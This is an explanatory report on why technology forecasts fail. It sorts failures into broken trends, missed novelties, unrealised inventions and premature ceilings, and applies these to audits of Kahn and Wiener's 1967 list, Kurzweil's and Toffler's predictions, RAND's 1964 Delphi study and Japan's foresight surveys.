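# Why technology forecasts fail: trends that stopped and developments nobody foresaw

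## What are a broken trend and a missed novelty?

Technology forecasting predicts which machines, materials and techniques people will have, when they will have them and how well they will work. Governments and companies use these forecasts to decide what to fund and build. The practice is more than a century old but became an organised discipline only after the Second World War. The US National Research Council, in *Persistent Forecasting of Disruptive Technologies* (2010), traces its modern form to *Toward New Horizons*, a survey of military technology that a committee under the engineer Theodore von Kármán wrote for the US Army Air Forces in 1945. The RAND Corporation, a research organisation that advised the Air Force, then developed several of the methods still in use, and many private firms took up forecasting in the 1960s and 1970s.

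Some of these forecasts failed because of a *broken trend*, a measured rate of improvement that forecasters assumed would continue but that slowed or stopped. In 1983 the sociologist Kingsley Davis calculated that if the pace of 1960 to 1980 continued, the share of American married women aged 25 to 44 in the labour force would reach the married men's figure, 97.1%, in fifteen years. Instead, the share of married women in work levelled off at about 60% in the early 1990s, according to *What we got wrong*, a European Union Institute for Security Studies (EUISS) review of old predictions. The 60% probably covers married women of all ages, so the real gap was smaller than the two numbers suggest, but still large.

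Other forecasts failed because of a *missed novelty*, an important development that they did not mention. Wilhelm Röntgen discovered X-rays in 1895, and the science-fiction writer Arthur C. Clarke remarked in *Profiles of the Future* (1962) that even the boldest prophets had never suggested that doctors would one day look inside a living body. Any forecast of medicine from 1890 would have left out one of the most useful instruments of the next century, even if everything it predicted had come true.

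### Failures that fit neither description

An *unrealised invention* is something new that someone forecast without an established trend behind it and that never arrived. In an article from about 1970 on life in the year 2001, Clarke thought that a few decades of effort could produce an animal, perhaps based on the chimpanzee, with a tenfold improvement in intelligence and disposition, and that its arrival on the labour market would end the shortage of servants. The idea seemed feasible, but he had no trend of rising chimpanzee intelligence to extend. He opened the article by saying that he did not know which of his futures would come about.

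A *premature ceiling* is a forecast that a trend would level off when in fact it continued. The International Energy Agency (IEA) became known for making such forecasts about solar power. Its outlooks of 2002 to 2010 projected that the world would add between 1 and 5 gigawatts of solar capacity in 2015. The world added 50, according to Unearthed's *Why does the IEA keep getting renewables wrong?* (2017). Unearthed belongs to the campaign group Greenpeace, but less partisan observers describe the same pattern. Koomey's *A quick investigation of solar PV projections* discusses a graph by his colleague Auke Hoekstra in which each new projection starts from the latest, higher figure and then runs flat. pv magazine reported in *IEA's World Energy Outlook systemically underestimates solar PV development* (2025) that even the most progressive scenarios had fallen far short of actual growth.

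The IEA replies that its main scenarios are assessments based on present policy, not forecasts. That defense has some merit for the long-range outlooks but less for the agency's medium-term market reports, which covered only the next few years. After a record 153 gigawatts of new renewable capacity in 2015, the IEA expected 148 in 2016, 134 in 2017 and 131 in 2018, as Carbon Brief's *How have IEA renewable forecasts changed?* showed.

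Forecasters have made the same mistake about human lifespan for much longer. Oeppen and Vaupel (2002), in *Broken limits to life expectancy*, found that life expectancy in the best-performing countries had risen by three months a year for 160 years, while mortality experts repeatedly claimed that it was close to its limit. In the 1960s, many believed that mortality could fall little further because medicine had nearly eradicated communicable diseases in rich countries. They predicted the end of the trend too early because they missed a novelty, the later fall in deaths from cardiovascular disease. *Potential and challenges for sustainable progress in human longevity*, a January 2026 paper, calls this the cardiovascular revolution. The same paper reports that gains in life expectancy are now slowing, particularly in Western Europe, so a forecast of a limit made today may turn out to be right.

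A forecast can fail even when the technology works, because people do not want it, cannot afford it or ban it. Google Glass, a pair of spectacles with an internet connection, worked but flopped. Concorde carried passengers faster than sound but never earned enough. The EUISS cites both, along with the opposite case of text messaging, which its developers regarded as a side-tool but which was an instant success. To illustrate bans and boycotts, the National Research Council gives a hypothetical example in which the seed company Monsanto develops genetically modified rice and loses the market to public opposition around the world. Clarke had expected people to reach the Moon, but in his 1999 foreword he admitted that he had never imagined they would then abandon it. He thought their return depended on politics and economics as much as on technology.

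Lack of demand can cause more than one of the failures above. A Moon base that nobody pays for is an unrealised invention. If airlines stop buying faster aircraft, the result is a broken trend.

A forecast can also prompt policies that stop the trend it predicted. Governments agreed to ban chlorofluorocarbons in 1987, which halted the depletion of the ozone layer, and technicians repaired computers that might otherwise have crashed on 1 January 2000. The EUISS counts these forecasts as successful warnings. An auditor who marks them as plain errors penalises forecasters for giving useful warnings.

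### Clarke's failure of nerve and failure of imagination

*Profiles of the Future* opens with confident statements by experts that something could not be done. Clarke sorted them into two classes. A *failure of nerve* occurs when the forecaster has all the relevant facts but cannot accept the conclusion they lead to. In Clarke's best-known example, the astronomer Simon Newcomb argued that no combination of known substances, machines and forces could make a practical flying machine. The basic facts of aeronautics were already in print, and the Wright brothers were mounting an engine on wings at about the same time.

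Another astronomer, J. W. Campbell, calculated in 1941 that a rocket would have to weigh a million tons at take-off to carry one pound to the Moon and back. Clarke put the correct figure at roughly one ton per pound. Campbell's mathematics was sound, but he had assumed an inefficient path and an acceleration so low that the rocket would burn most of its fuel working against gravity near the ground.

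A *failure of imagination* occurs when a forecaster reasons correctly from the known facts but does not allow for vital facts that are still undiscovered. The philosopher Auguste Comte wrote in 1835 that astronomers could never learn the chemical composition of the stars. The spectroscope, which identifies elements from the light they emit or absorb, proved him wrong. Ernest Rutherford, who did more than anyone to reveal the structure of the atom, mocked people who hoped to harness its energy. He did not foresee a nuclear reaction that releases more energy than it takes to start. Clarke notes that physicists started the first such chain reaction, in Chicago, only five years after Rutherford's death in 1937.

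Clarke's failure of imagination resembles a missed novelty, but Comte and Rutherford each ruled something out, while a forecaster who misses a novelty has usually said nothing about it. His failure of nerve resembles a premature ceiling, although Newcomb was denying that a first flight could happen and had no rising trend to consider. Clarke has no category for the broken trend or the unrealised invention. He collected claims that something was impossible, so nearly all the failures he lists come from pessimism. When he says that failure of nerve "seems to be the more common", he is comparing two ways of expecting too little and leaving out the forecasters who expected too much.

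His remedy is biased the same way. He wanted forecasters to follow all technical extrapolations to their logical conclusion, which helps them avoid setting a ceiling too early but reliably produces broken trends. He did say that people will achieve anything theoretically possible only on the condition that "it is desired greatly enough", but that condition has to cover cost, taste and politics.

Clarke later used his second label more loosely. In the article of about 1970 he applied it to the chief engineer of the British Post Office, who supposedly saw no need for the telephone because Britain had plenty of messenger boys. The telephone already existed, but the engineer did not foresee how people would use it. *Profiles of the Future* also contains a table of sixteen "unexpected" discoveries, such as X-rays and lasers, beside sixteen "expected" ones, such as flying machines and immortality.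 Kevin Kelly points out in *Expected and Unexpected Inventions*, on his site The Technium, that Clarke did not search old writings for the earliest mention of each item. He asked whether a great inventor of the past would have found it baffling. The table therefore does not show how often forecasters miss novelties.

### Risk, uncertainty and ignorance

The National Research Council committee separates the two main failures more sharply, using a distinction it adapted from a 1992 article by the economist Malte Faber and colleagues. Forecasters face *risk* when they think they know the probabilities of the possible outcomes. They face *uncertainty* when they can list the outcomes but not the probabilities, and *ignorance* when they cannot list the outcomes.

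A broken trend involves risk or uncertainty. Anyone who extends a curve can also assign a probability to its flattening before 2000, even if the estimate is poor. X-rays were a missed novelty, because nobody in 1890 could have assigned a probability to their discovery.

The committee calls ignorance *closed* when people are unwilling or unable to recognise that some outcomes are unknown to them, which describes Comte well, and *open* when they admit it. It lists four sources of surprise under open ignorance. In *personal ignorance*, an individual lacks knowledge that others have. In *communal ignorance*, a whole group lacks it, often because its members think alike. In *complexity ignorance*, analysts may have the data but lack adequate tools for understanding a complicated system. In *novelty ignorance*, forecasters fail to anticipate outside shocks, or changes in preferences, technologies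 or institutions.

Novelty ignorance and missed novelty overlap only partly. A sudden change in public taste counts as novelty ignorance but not as a missed novelty, and a forecaster can miss a novelty through personal ignorance when specialists already know about it. The committee recommends a more varied group of forecasters to reduce personal and communal ignorance, because together they will know more. It can recommend only rehearsal for novelty ignorance, in which planners simulate various shocks and prepare for the effects without expecting to predict when the shocks will happen. Herman Kahn, who pioneered scenario planning at RAND during the early cold war, took a similar approach. He often began with a "surprise-free" scenario while recognising that a future without surprises was unlikely.

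### Three ways of making a forecast

*Extrapolation* is forecasting by continuing a past trend. The forecaster fits a line or curve to past measurements and reads off a later value, as people have done for decades with Moore's law, the steady improvement of computer chips. The method depends on the causes of the trend continuing, and it can't forecast something for which there are no measurements yet.

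A *Delphi study* is a survey in which anonymous experts answer questions, see the group's answers and answer again. The rounds continue until the answers settle or the organisers reach a preset limit. RAND developed the method to stop dominant personalities from swaying a panel. The experts can name things that do not yet exist, but some researchers believe that the push for consensus suppresses valuable minority views.

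A *technology roadmap* is a plan that sets out which technical targets an industry or agency expects to meet, and when. Sandia National Laboratories' *Introduction to technology roadmapping* (1997) takes as its model the process that the US semiconductor industry built around a 1992 workshop. Participants identified common performance targets, alternative technologies and milestones for reaching them, and a shared path for research. A roadmap is partly a promise, because the people who write it can also work to meet its targets.

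### Hit rate and coverage

An *audit* is a later check of old forecasts against what happened, in which the auditor marks each prediction true or false. This works for broken trends, unrealised inventions and premature ceilings, because each involves a false prediction, but it doesn't detect missed novelties, which the forecasts left out.

Suppose a panel in 1970 published 100 forecasts for the year 2000, much as Herman Kahn and Anthony Wiener published a list of 100 innovations in 1967. An auditor finds that 45 of them came true, so the *hit rate*, the share of forecasts that came true, is 45%. Another researcher, who has not read the forecasts, lists the 40 most important technical developments between 1970 and 2000, then checks the forecasts and finds 25 of them there. *Coverage*, the share of important later developments that the forecasts mentioned, is 25/40, or 62.5%. The other 15 are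 missed novelties, which the auditor would not have found by checking only the original forecasts.

The 62.5% can't be worked out from the 45%. The 45 correct forecasts could have included all 40 important developments, or they could all have been about unimportant ones, so the same hit rate is compatible with any coverage from zero to 100%. Forecasters can also raise one figure while lowering the other. If the panel had published only its ten safest forecasts, each about a single development, and nine had come true, its hit rate would have been 90% and its coverage at most 10/40, or 25%. A panel that published a thousand wild guesses would probably have a low hit rate and high coverage.

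If the panel had forecast mobile phones for 1980 and they reached the public a few years later, a strict auditor would mark the forecast false, but a researcher measuring coverage would still count the phones as mentioned. To measure coverage, someone also has to decide which 40 developments were important and whether the internet counts as one of them or ten. The hit rate avoids that judgement, but vague predictions are hard to score. One European report forecast that people would come to feel empowered as part of a global community, which the EUISS calls impossible to verify. An auditor has to drop such predictions or guess whether they came true.

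The EUISS review says it is concerned "not with the things that were missed", such as the Arab Spring, Brexit and the attacks of 11 September 2001. Yet it concludes that "we struggle less with thinking up new developments" than with anticipating how people will respond to them. Its cases, which include Google Glass and Concorde, support the point that people's responses are hard to anticipate. They cannot support the comparison, because the review excludes developments that nobody thought up.

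## Why did the futurists of the 1960s get so much wrong?

In 1967 Herman Kahn and Anthony Wiener published *The Year 2000*, the best-known work of professional futurism of its decade. The book drew on five years of work at the Hudson Institute, a policy research organisation that Kahn co-founded after leaving RAND. It listed 100 technical innovations as very likely by the end of the century, including home video recorders and satellite television, but also human hibernation, programmed dreams and artificial moons to light large areas at night.

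Kahn and Wiener printed nearly the same list in *Toward the Year 2000* (1967), a special issue of the journal *Daedalus*, where they wrote that innovation in these areas would "almost certainly occur". They deliberately began with 25 items they thought most readers would call progress, followed by 25 that governments might want to discourage. They added the last 50 partly to show that anyone could fairly easily list 100 innovations that were almost certain and very significant.

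### Albright's audit

Richard Albright of Bell Labs published the fullest audit of the list. Albright (2002), in *What can past technology forecasts tell us about the future?*, gave it to eight experts with industrial and academic backgrounds, who marked each item independently on a five-point scale:

1. "Bingo", a remarkable prediction that had come true
2. "Okay", a good prediction that had come true
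3. "Not Yet", something that might still happen
4. "Oops", simply wrong
5. "What?", as in "What were they thinking?"

Albright counted an item as accurate if its eight marks averaged 2 or lower. About 45% of the items passed, according to *Evaluation of Some Technology Forecasts from “The Year 2000”* (Muehlhauser, 2016), a review for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy.

The averaging has odd effects. If seven judges marked an item "Okay" and one marked it "Not Yet", it averaged 2.125 and failed. If four judges marked it "Bingo" and four "Not Yet", it averaged exactly 2 and passed, although half the judges thought it had not happened. Muehlhauser points out that averaging ranked categories is technically improper but doubts it changes the overall result.

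The four best-rated items were cheap high-capacity communication, pervasive business use of computers, direct satellite broadcasts to homes, and multiple uses for lasers. The four worst were long hibernation, nuclear explosives for mining and power, cheap ground-based missile defence, and short hibernation. The judges agreed most on plainly worded items, such as the satellite broadcasts, and least on vague ones, such as new techniques for keeping fit.

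Albright then split the items into nine fields. A summary of the audit, *What Can Past Technology Forecasts Tell Us About the Future?* (2002), lists them as infrastructure and transportation, health and humans, materials, defence, computers and communication, aerospace, biotechnology and agriculture, environment, and lifestyle. About 80% of the forecasts in computers and communication were correct, compared with about 50% or less in every other field.

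Others have graded the same list and reached different results. The futurist Andy Hines thought the judges' score looked low, so he regraded all 100 items and found that 49% had clearly occurred by 2000 and another 25% were close. Rantanen (2007), a Finnish engineer and science journalist, counted only about 20 successes, partly because he grouped unclear outcomes with the failures. He also marked lasers as a miss because people use them less than Kahn and Wiener predicted, whereas Albright's judges put that item among the best four. Rantanen's count is probably too harsh, and Albright's figure, which Hines came close to reproducing, is the better estimate. None of these scores accounts for developments the list left out, which in Rantanen's view include the personal computer.

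Albright attributes the success of the computing forecasts to trends that were already visible in 1967. Computers and communication equipment had been growing more capable and cheaper for years. Greater capability allowed more complex uses, and lower cost let more people experiment and contribute, which kept the improvement going. He therefore advises forecasters to look for sustained trends in the underlying technologies.

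This explanation is plausible, but Albright reached it after he knew which trend had lasted. Aircraft had also improved for decades before 1967, and a forecaster who followed his advice that year would have been as confident about transport as about computers. No more than half of the transport forecasts came true. Forecasters also need a reason to think a trend will continue.

### How sure were Kahn and Wiener?

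In the book, Kahn and Wiener wrote that for each of the 100 innovations, one could find a responsible opinion that there was a "great likelihood" of it arriving before 2000. They said they "would probably agree with about 90-95 per cent of these estimates". If they meant that at least 90 of the innovations would arrive, they were badly overconfident. Muehlhauser compares them with untrained people answering general knowledge questions of medium or hard difficulty, who are right 70% to 80% of the time when they say they are 90% sure.

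He considers a milder reading, in which they agreed only that 90% to 95% of the items had a good chance, perhaps 65% to 90% each. He rejects it because the book then lists 25 "less likely" possibilities, which Kahn and Wiener describe as even-money bets, give or take a factor of five. Those odds range from 1:5 to 5:1, or probabilities of about 17% to 83%. If the main list was more likely than these, each of its items must have had a probability above 83%.

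Kahn and Wiener also wrote that the book did not try to predict any particular aspect of the future, and many of the items are loosely worded. Muehlhauser adds that nobody asked other experts in 1967 to rate the same items, so it is hard to say how good 45% is. The charge of overconfidence does not depend on that comparison, though, and it holds even on the milder reading, because 45% is also well below 65%.

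### Twenty failures, sorted by kind

None of these audits divides the failures into broken trends and unrealised inventions, so the sorting in the table is this report's own. The table covers the first twenty items on the list for which most of what the item named was not in ordinary use by the end of 2000, leaving out items too vague to judge, such as new techniques in adult education.

A failed prediction counts as a broken trend only if a rate of improvement measured by 1967 would have produced the innovation by 2000 had it continued. Otherwise it counts as an unrealised invention, even if the innovation arrived after 2000. Like any audit of predictions, this one cannot include developments that the forecasters missed. It also cannot include forecasts that a technology would stop improving sooner than it did, because every item predicted something new.

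| Item | Forecast | Category | Note |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 | New power sources for fixed installations, such as generators driven by hot ionised gas | Unrealised invention (doubtful) | Most power still came from burning fossil fuels |
| 10 | Batteries, fuel cells, magnetic levitation or turbines for ground transport | Unrealised invention (doubtful) | Battery cars became common only after 2000 |
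| 16 | Effective control of appetite and weight | Unrealised invention | Effective drugs came about two decades late |
| 19 | Hibernation for hours or days | Unrealised invention | |
| 21 | Controlled, "super-effective" relaxation and sleep | Unrealised invention | |
| 27 | Nuclear explosives for mining, digging and power | Unrealised invention (doubtful) | Tests took place, but it never became ordinary practice |
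| 31 | Some control of weather or climate | Unrealised invention | People seeded clouds, with disputed effect |
| 35 | Hibernation for months or years | Unrealised invention | |
| 42 | Genetic control over a person's basic constitution | Unrealised invention | |
| 45 | Synthetic food and drink able to compete with the natural kind | Unrealised invention | Vitamins are an exception |
| 48 | Harmless ways of overindulging | Unrealised invention | |
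| 51 | Permanent crewed satellites, Moon bases and interplanetary travel | Broken trend | Crewed space stations did exist by 2000 |
| 53 | Permanently inhabited undersea installations | Unrealised invention (doubtful) | A few experiments in the 1960s, too few for a trend |
| 54 | Automated grocery and department stores | Unrealised invention | Feasible, but shoppers did not want them |
| 58 | Chemicals that improve memory and learning | Unrealised invention | |
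| 63 | Mechanical or chemical aids to analytical ability | Unrealised invention | Computers help, but not in the direct way the item suggests |
| 67 | Commercial extraction of oil from shale | Unrealised invention | Large-scale output began after 2000 |
| 68 | Recoverable boosters for cheap space launches | Broken trend | Launch costs fell in the 1960s, then stopped falling |
| 69 | Individual flying platforms | Unrealised invention (doubtful) | |
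| 79 | Cheap, reasonably effective ground-based missile defence | Unrealised invention | |

Two of the twenty are broken trends and eighteen are unrealised inventions. Five of the eighteen are doubtful cases, all involving new ways to supply energy or machines that would use a lot of it. If the long rise in energy use per person counts as the trend behind them, they are broken trends too, and the split becomes seven to thirteen.

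The choice of items is also debatable. The table omits item 5, new airborne vehicles, because hovercraft and vertical take-off aircraft were in service by 2000, but the item also included giant supersonic jets, which never appeared. Counting it as a failure would add a broken trend and push missile defence out of the twenty.

Few of the failures are broken trends, partly because Kahn and Wiener set out to list innovations rather than extend measured trends. Eight of the twenty failures concern the human body or mind, and in 1967 nobody had a trend of improving hibernation or memory to extend.

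### Did past progress predict too much?

The economist John Kay gave a different explanation in *The future is not what it used to be* (1998). He argued that anyone who in 1966 had projected the historic pace of change in materials, transport, pharmacology and lifestyle would have expected far more than occurred, and that the Hudson Institute made this projection. Electronics was the one area where they would have expected too little. If he is right, most of the failed forecasts on the list extended trends that did not continue.

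His argument is strong for transport. Travellers normally crossed the Atlantic by ocean liner in 1939 and could fly across in six hours in 1969. In 1999 the flight was essentially the same, with more comfortable seats. A forecaster in 1969 who expected a similar gain over the next thirty years would have been badly wrong, and the supersonic jets in item 5 look like that kind of extrapolation. But the personal flying platforms on the list are not an extrapolation from faster airliners.

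Kay gives little evidence about materials beyond remarking that the fabrics people wear have not changed much. The list's main materials forecasts (stronger structural materials, better fabrics and new materials for appliances) are so general that carbon fibre and Kevlar largely meet them. Albright's judges marked half or fewer of the materials forecasts as correct, but that does not show that progress had slowed. To show that, Kay would need measured rates of improvement before and after 1967, which he does not give.

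His argument is weakest for drugs. Kahn and Wiener's boldest failed medical forecasts, such as hibernation and memory chemicals, did not extrapolate from any existing rate of progress. Their forecasts that built on the pharmacology of the 1960s, including more varied drugs for mood, new kinds of birth control and better chemical treatment of mental illness, came true at least in part.

Kay also assumes that Kahn and Wiener drew the list from historic trends, but they never explained how they chose the items. A reviewer complained about this in The New York Review of Books in September 1968, writing that the technical predictions had "no more than amusement value" without the reasoning behind them. The reviewer did call the projections of population and national output interesting.

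Those projections test Kay's argument because they are real extrapolations. Kahn and Wiener put US national output in 2000 at between $1,500 billion and nearly $4,000 billion in 1965 dollars, with a best estimate close to the top of the range. The economy grew a little more than threefold, from $692 billion in 1965 to about $2,300 billion in 2000. The best estimate was too high because growth slowed after the early 1970s and broke the trend, but the range was wide enough to contain the result.

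They did better on world population. Continuing the trends of the time would have given 7.2 billion people in 2000, but they expected growth to slow and forecast 6.4 billion. The actual figure was about 6.1 billion, so growth slowed even more than they had expected.

### Kurzweil, Toffler and exponential growth

Later futurists relied much more openly on extrapolation. In 2022 the programmer Dan Luu graded people on Wikipedia's list of well-known futurists whose predictions were old enough to check. Patrick Dixon had the best score, 10%. The physicist Michio Kaku got 3% for the part of his 1997 book *Visions* that Luu read. Several others, including Alvin Toffler, made predictions that were mostly too vague to score.

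The inventor Ray Kurzweil is the most striking case because his supporters put his accuracy at 86%, while Luu put it at 7%. The higher figure comes from an article by Peter Diamandis, who counted 115 of 147 predictions as correct and another 12 as essentially correct. Luu graded the list that Diamandis had cited.

Much of the gap arises because Luu marked a prediction correct only if it was true as written. Volunteers who graded Kurzweil's 1999 predictions more leniently found roughly half of those for 2009 right. Stuart Armstrong's follow-up, *Assessing Kurzweil predictions about 2019* (2020), found that more than half of those for 2019 were strongly wrong. In the discussion of *Assessing Kurzweil*, one grader thought Kurzweil had overestimated changes in hardware and biology but had done much better on software.

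Kurzweil's method was to find an exponential trend and assume that it would continue or speed up. In 2001 he wrote that the human lifespan was growing by almost half a year every year and that within ten years it would be growing by more than a year every year. By his reasoning, a person's remaining life expectancy would then stop shrinking.

Luu checked the starting figure and found that life expectancy was rising by about 0.2 years per year in the United States and 0.3 worldwide. Much of the worldwide gain came from poorer countries catching up. Kurzweil had exaggerated the trend and then assumed that it would accelerate. His forecast could fail even while life expectancy kept rising, because he had extrapolated from a rate that nobody had measured.

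Kurzweil's forecast for computers did involve a trend that stopped. He expected their performance to grow faster than exponentially, partly because chipmakers had recently been beating their own targets, but he ignored what was producing the growth. Engineers already doubted that this pace could last. For decades, smaller transistors had been able to run faster without producing more heat per unit of area, a relation called Dennard scaling, and engineers expected it to end soon. According to Luu, undergraduate courses at the time taught that it would.

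A small error in an estimated exponential growth rate leads to a large error in a long-term forecast. A quantity that doubles every two years grows about 33,000-fold in thirty years, while one that doubles every three years grows about 1,000-fold. A forecaster who mistakes one rate for the other will therefore be wrong by a factor of 32, even if the trend never stops.

Toffler's *Future Shock* (1970) made a similar argument about society. He pointed to population, economic output and the speed of travel, and implied that their growth would continue or accelerate until people could no longer cope with the pace of change. He put the economy's doubling time at fifteen years and strongly implied that this rate would hold for at least seventy years, making the economy about 25 times larger. He cited travel speeds of 100 miles an hour in the 1880s, 400 in 1938, 800 by 1958 and 18,000 in orbit.

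Luu writes that Toffler had an "incredible knack" for declaring a trend important just when it was about to stop. Those trends clearly stopped, but Toffler attached so few dates and quantities to his predictions that no one can fairly calculate his hit rate.

A forecaster can also be right about a trend and wrong about its consequences. Dixon correctly expected phone lines to become cheaper but wrongly concluded that households would have a huge number of them by 2005. Pessimists were no more reliable. The biologist Paul Ehrlich wrote in 1968 that hundreds of millions of people would starve in the 1970s because harvests could not keep up with population. He underestimated how much food production could grow.

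The forecasters Luu contrasts with the futurists did better. The programmer Steve Yegge got about half of his 2004 predictions right, and Microsoft's leaders foresaw much of the internet's development in the 1990s. Luu thinks they succeeded because they understood their subjects in detail. But he chose them from memory, knowing that they had done well, and most of their predictions concerned software. That may have helped them, since Albright's results suggest that forecasts were easiest in that field.

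### The energy argument

The engineer J. Storrs Hall attributes many of these failures to a single cause. *Running on Empty* (Hall, 2021), a chapter of his book on flying cars, starts from the historian Henry Adams's observation that world coal output doubled about every ten years between 1840 and 1900. Adams checked this rate against the horsepower of ocean steamers. Halving the 30,000 horsepower of 1905 every ten years gave 234 horsepower for 1835, which he considered close enough.

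Hall calls the long rise in usable energy, about 7% a year, the Henry Adams Curve. He divides it into 3% from population growth, 2% from greater efficiency and 2% from higher energy use per person. US energy use per person followed its 2% trend quite well until the 1970s and then went flat.

In *Where Is My Flying Car?*, Hall argues that any technological prediction from the 1950s and 1960s depended on energy use continuing to grow. When that growth stopped, machines that needed a lot of power, such as flying cars, failed to arrive. Money and talent moved into fields such as computing, where energy was not a major factor, and progress there sped up.

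This would account for the pattern that Albright found. The writer Dan Wang noticed a similar one in 2015 when he read a collection of forecasts from the magazine *Popular Mechanics*. Most of those made before 1950 had come true, while most of the later ones had not, except in communications. Wang wondered whether the common cause of the failures was that nuclear power had not made energy extremely cheap. He admitted that the collection was a picture book, not a systematic sample.

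In a comment on Hall's chapter, a reader used computing to argue that flat energy use need not mean stagnation, because people can learn to do more with the same energy. Hall answered that efficiency had always been part of the curve, with the largest relative gains in the eighteenth century, and that better computers had done little for people such as waitresses and truck drivers. His answer is reasonable as far as it goes, because energy use per person had previously kept rising even as efficiency improved.

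A more serious problem is that energy use per person depends on which machines people own, so the flat line might be the result of flying cars failing to arrive instead of the reason for it. *Where Is My Flying Car?* (Seliger, 2020), a review of the book, gives a simpler explanation, that flying is hard, uses a lot of energy and has catastrophic results when it goes wrong. Cheap power would help with the energy use but would not make a mid-air collision less deadly.

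If energy use per person had grown 2% a year from 1970 to 2000, it would have risen by about 80%. The extra energy might have made faster aircraft and more space travel possible, but nobody would have learned from it how to put a person into hibernation. Even if the energy trend caused all five doubtful cases in the table, Hall's argument does not explain thirteen of the twenty failures.

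## What did the Delphi studies get wrong?

Kahn and Wiener never explained how they chose their 100 innovations, so nobody can tell where their judgement went wrong. A Delphi study leaves a better record because its organisers collect every round of answers. Gordon and Helmer (1964), in *Report on a Long-Range Forecasting Study*, described the best-known early example, a year-long attempt at RAND to forecast the next fifty years.

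### How the 1964 study worked

Theodore Gordon and Olaf Helmer approached about 150 people, and 82 answered at least one questionnaire. Of the 82 respondents, 42 were RAND staff or consultants and only six were European. The respondents formed six panels, on scientific breakthroughs, population, automation, space, the prevention of war, and future weapons. Each panel answered four questionnaires about two months apart and returned 14 or 15 forms per round. The experts did not debate the questions face to face.

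The science panel's four rounds went as follows:

1. The experts listed inventions and breakthroughs that they thought both urgently needed and feasible within fifty years. The organisers merged the answers into 49 items.
2. For each item, every expert divided 100% of probability among several future periods. From this the organisers worked out the year by which that expert gave the item an even chance. They reported the median of these years and the two quartiles, which enclose the middle half of the answers.
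3. The organisers found reasonable agreement on 10 items and invited anyone who strongly disagreed to say why. They chose 17 of the other 39 for further work, reworded some of them, and asked for reasons from experts whose dates lay far from the rest.
4. The experts saw the majority's opinion beside the minority's reasons and gave their final dates.

The median forecast for the chemical correction of hereditary defects moved from 1993 to 2000 and stayed there, while the middle half of the answers narrowed from 1982–2033 to 1990–2010. For personality-changing drugs, the median moved from 2050 to 2000 and then to 1983. The organisers had reworded that item between rounds, so the experts may have been answering a different question instead of changing their minds. Across four of the panels, the final range was typically about five-eighths as wide as the original.

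The experts disagreed more about events they placed further in the future. If the median date for an event was *x* years ahead, the middle half of the answers ran on average from 2*x*/3 to 5*x*/3 years ahead. For a median date of 2000, which was 36 years away, that means 1988 to 2024. Some panels also gave the year by which they were 90% confident an event would happen, which was typically 1.8 times as far off as the year by which they gave it an even chance. For example, an expert who gave an event an even chance by 1984 would typically have been 90% sure of it by 2000.

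### What happened to the forecasts

Mullins (2018), in *Retrospective Analysis of Long-Term Forecasts*, checked 61 of the study's forecasts as part of a wider audit. A forecast passed if its date was wrong by no more than 30% of the time between making the forecast and the predicted date. For forecasts made in 1964, this allowed an error of six years either way for an event predicted for 1984, and about 11 years for one predicted for 2000. Mullins counted 11 successes, or 18%, but the percentage printed beside that count is 16.4%, which corresponds to ten.

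The table lists eight of the study's forecasts. Brackets show the middle half of the answers where Gordon and Helmer printed that range. The outcomes come mainly from Mullins's records.

| Forecast | Date given | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Global system of communication satellites | 1968 (1967–1970) | Global coverage in 1969 |
| Widespread automatic decision-making by management | 1979 (1977–1997) | Not at senior level by 2015 |
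| Automatic translation that improves world communication | By 1984 | About 2009, when Google Translate passed 40 languages |
| Permanent base on the Moon | By 1984 | Never |
| Controlled fusion power | 1986 (1980–2000) | Still experimental |
| Machine that scores above 150 on standard IQ tests | 1990 (1984–2000) | None by 2018, though language models can now answer such questions |
| Primitive artificial life in the laboratory | By 2000 | Self-replicating synthetic cell in 2010 |
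| World population of 5.1 billion | 2000 | Reached in 1988; about 6.1 billion in 2000 |

The score of 18% understates the panels' accuracy because of how Mullins dated some forecasts. Gordon and Helmer ended their study with sketches of the world in 1984 and 2000, which listed things the panels expected to exist by then. Mullins treated the year of the sketch as the forecast date. The space panel had predicted global satellite communication for 1968, one year before it arrived, but Mullins marked the forecast as a failure because 1969 is 15 years before 1984. The forecast of computerised library networks, which existed by 1971, was marked as a failure for the same reason.

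Some of the verdicts are also inconsistent. Mullins accepted that regional weather control had moved beyond experiments in 1971, because cloud-seeding programmes were in operation, but rejected military weather manipulation because nobody had proved that such methods work.

Mullins took 30 forecasts from the two sketches, and four passed. Six had happened too early, one (automatic translation) had come too late, and 18 had not happened. The remaining one, about high-IQ machines, has contradictory entries. Most of the failed forecasts were of things that had not happened at all. One of the 18 has happened since the audit. British and American regulators approved the first gene-editing treatment for sickle cell disease in 2023.

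The experts were also overconfident. By their own standard, they should have been about 90% sure that the items in the 1984 sketch would exist by 2000, but only seven of the 16 that Mullins checked did. That count is generous, because it includes the use of personality-changing drugs, and Mullins's evidence for that is a drug already on sale in France in 1961.

### Did the RAND failures rest on trends?

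Nine of the 18 forecasts that had not happened were about space. Six of them (a Moon base, mining on the Moon, deep-space laboratories, crewed flights past Venus and past Mars, and a landing on Mars) assumed that crewed spaceflight would keep expanding. By the rule applied to Kahn and Wiener's list, these are broken trends, though the trend was short because people had been flying in space for only three years. Gordon and Helmer thought the space panel agreed so closely about the near future because it relied on a firm timetable of planned missions.

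There was no measured rate of progress toward the other twelve, which include fusion power, a general vaccine against bacteria and viruses, and a universal language. All are unrealised inventions except the correction of hereditary defects, which came later than forecast. This gives about two unrealised inventions for every broken trend. The ratio is less lopsided than for Kahn and Wiener's list because so many of the RAND forecasts concerned space.

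The population forecast, which had the longest series of measurements behind it, erred in the opposite direction. The panel knew what a continuation of past growth would look like, but most of its experts expected birth control to make the population level off, so the middle half of the answers lay entirely below the projected curve. The panel's figure for 2000 was about a billion too low, while extrapolating past growth would have given a figure too high by roughly the same amount.

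The panel's longer-range forecast was worse. It expected about 8 billion people in 2100, and the world already had 7.8 billion in 2020, as Bauman (2020) noted in *How Accurate Were Predictions for the Future?*, a short look back for RAND. The panel set a premature ceiling, since growth slowed later and less than it expected. In 1964, Gordon and Helmer themselves wondered whether the panel would have remained so optimistic after another round or two of argument.

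### Japan's national surveys

Japan has run a national Delphi survey about every five years since 1971. Each has only two rounds and looks about thirty years ahead. The National Institute of Science and Technology Policy (NISTEP) has been responsible for them since the fifth survey, in 1992. They are far larger than the RAND study. The 1971 survey covered 644 topics and drew 2,482 replies, and the 1992 survey covered 1,149 topics and drew 2,385.

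For its ninth survey, NISTEP had twelve expert panels check the 4,320 topics in its first five surveys. The panels marked each topic as fully, partially or not realised. Yokoo (2011) reported in *Have Past Foresight exercises been able to correctly indicate future directions?* that around 70% were fully or partially realised.

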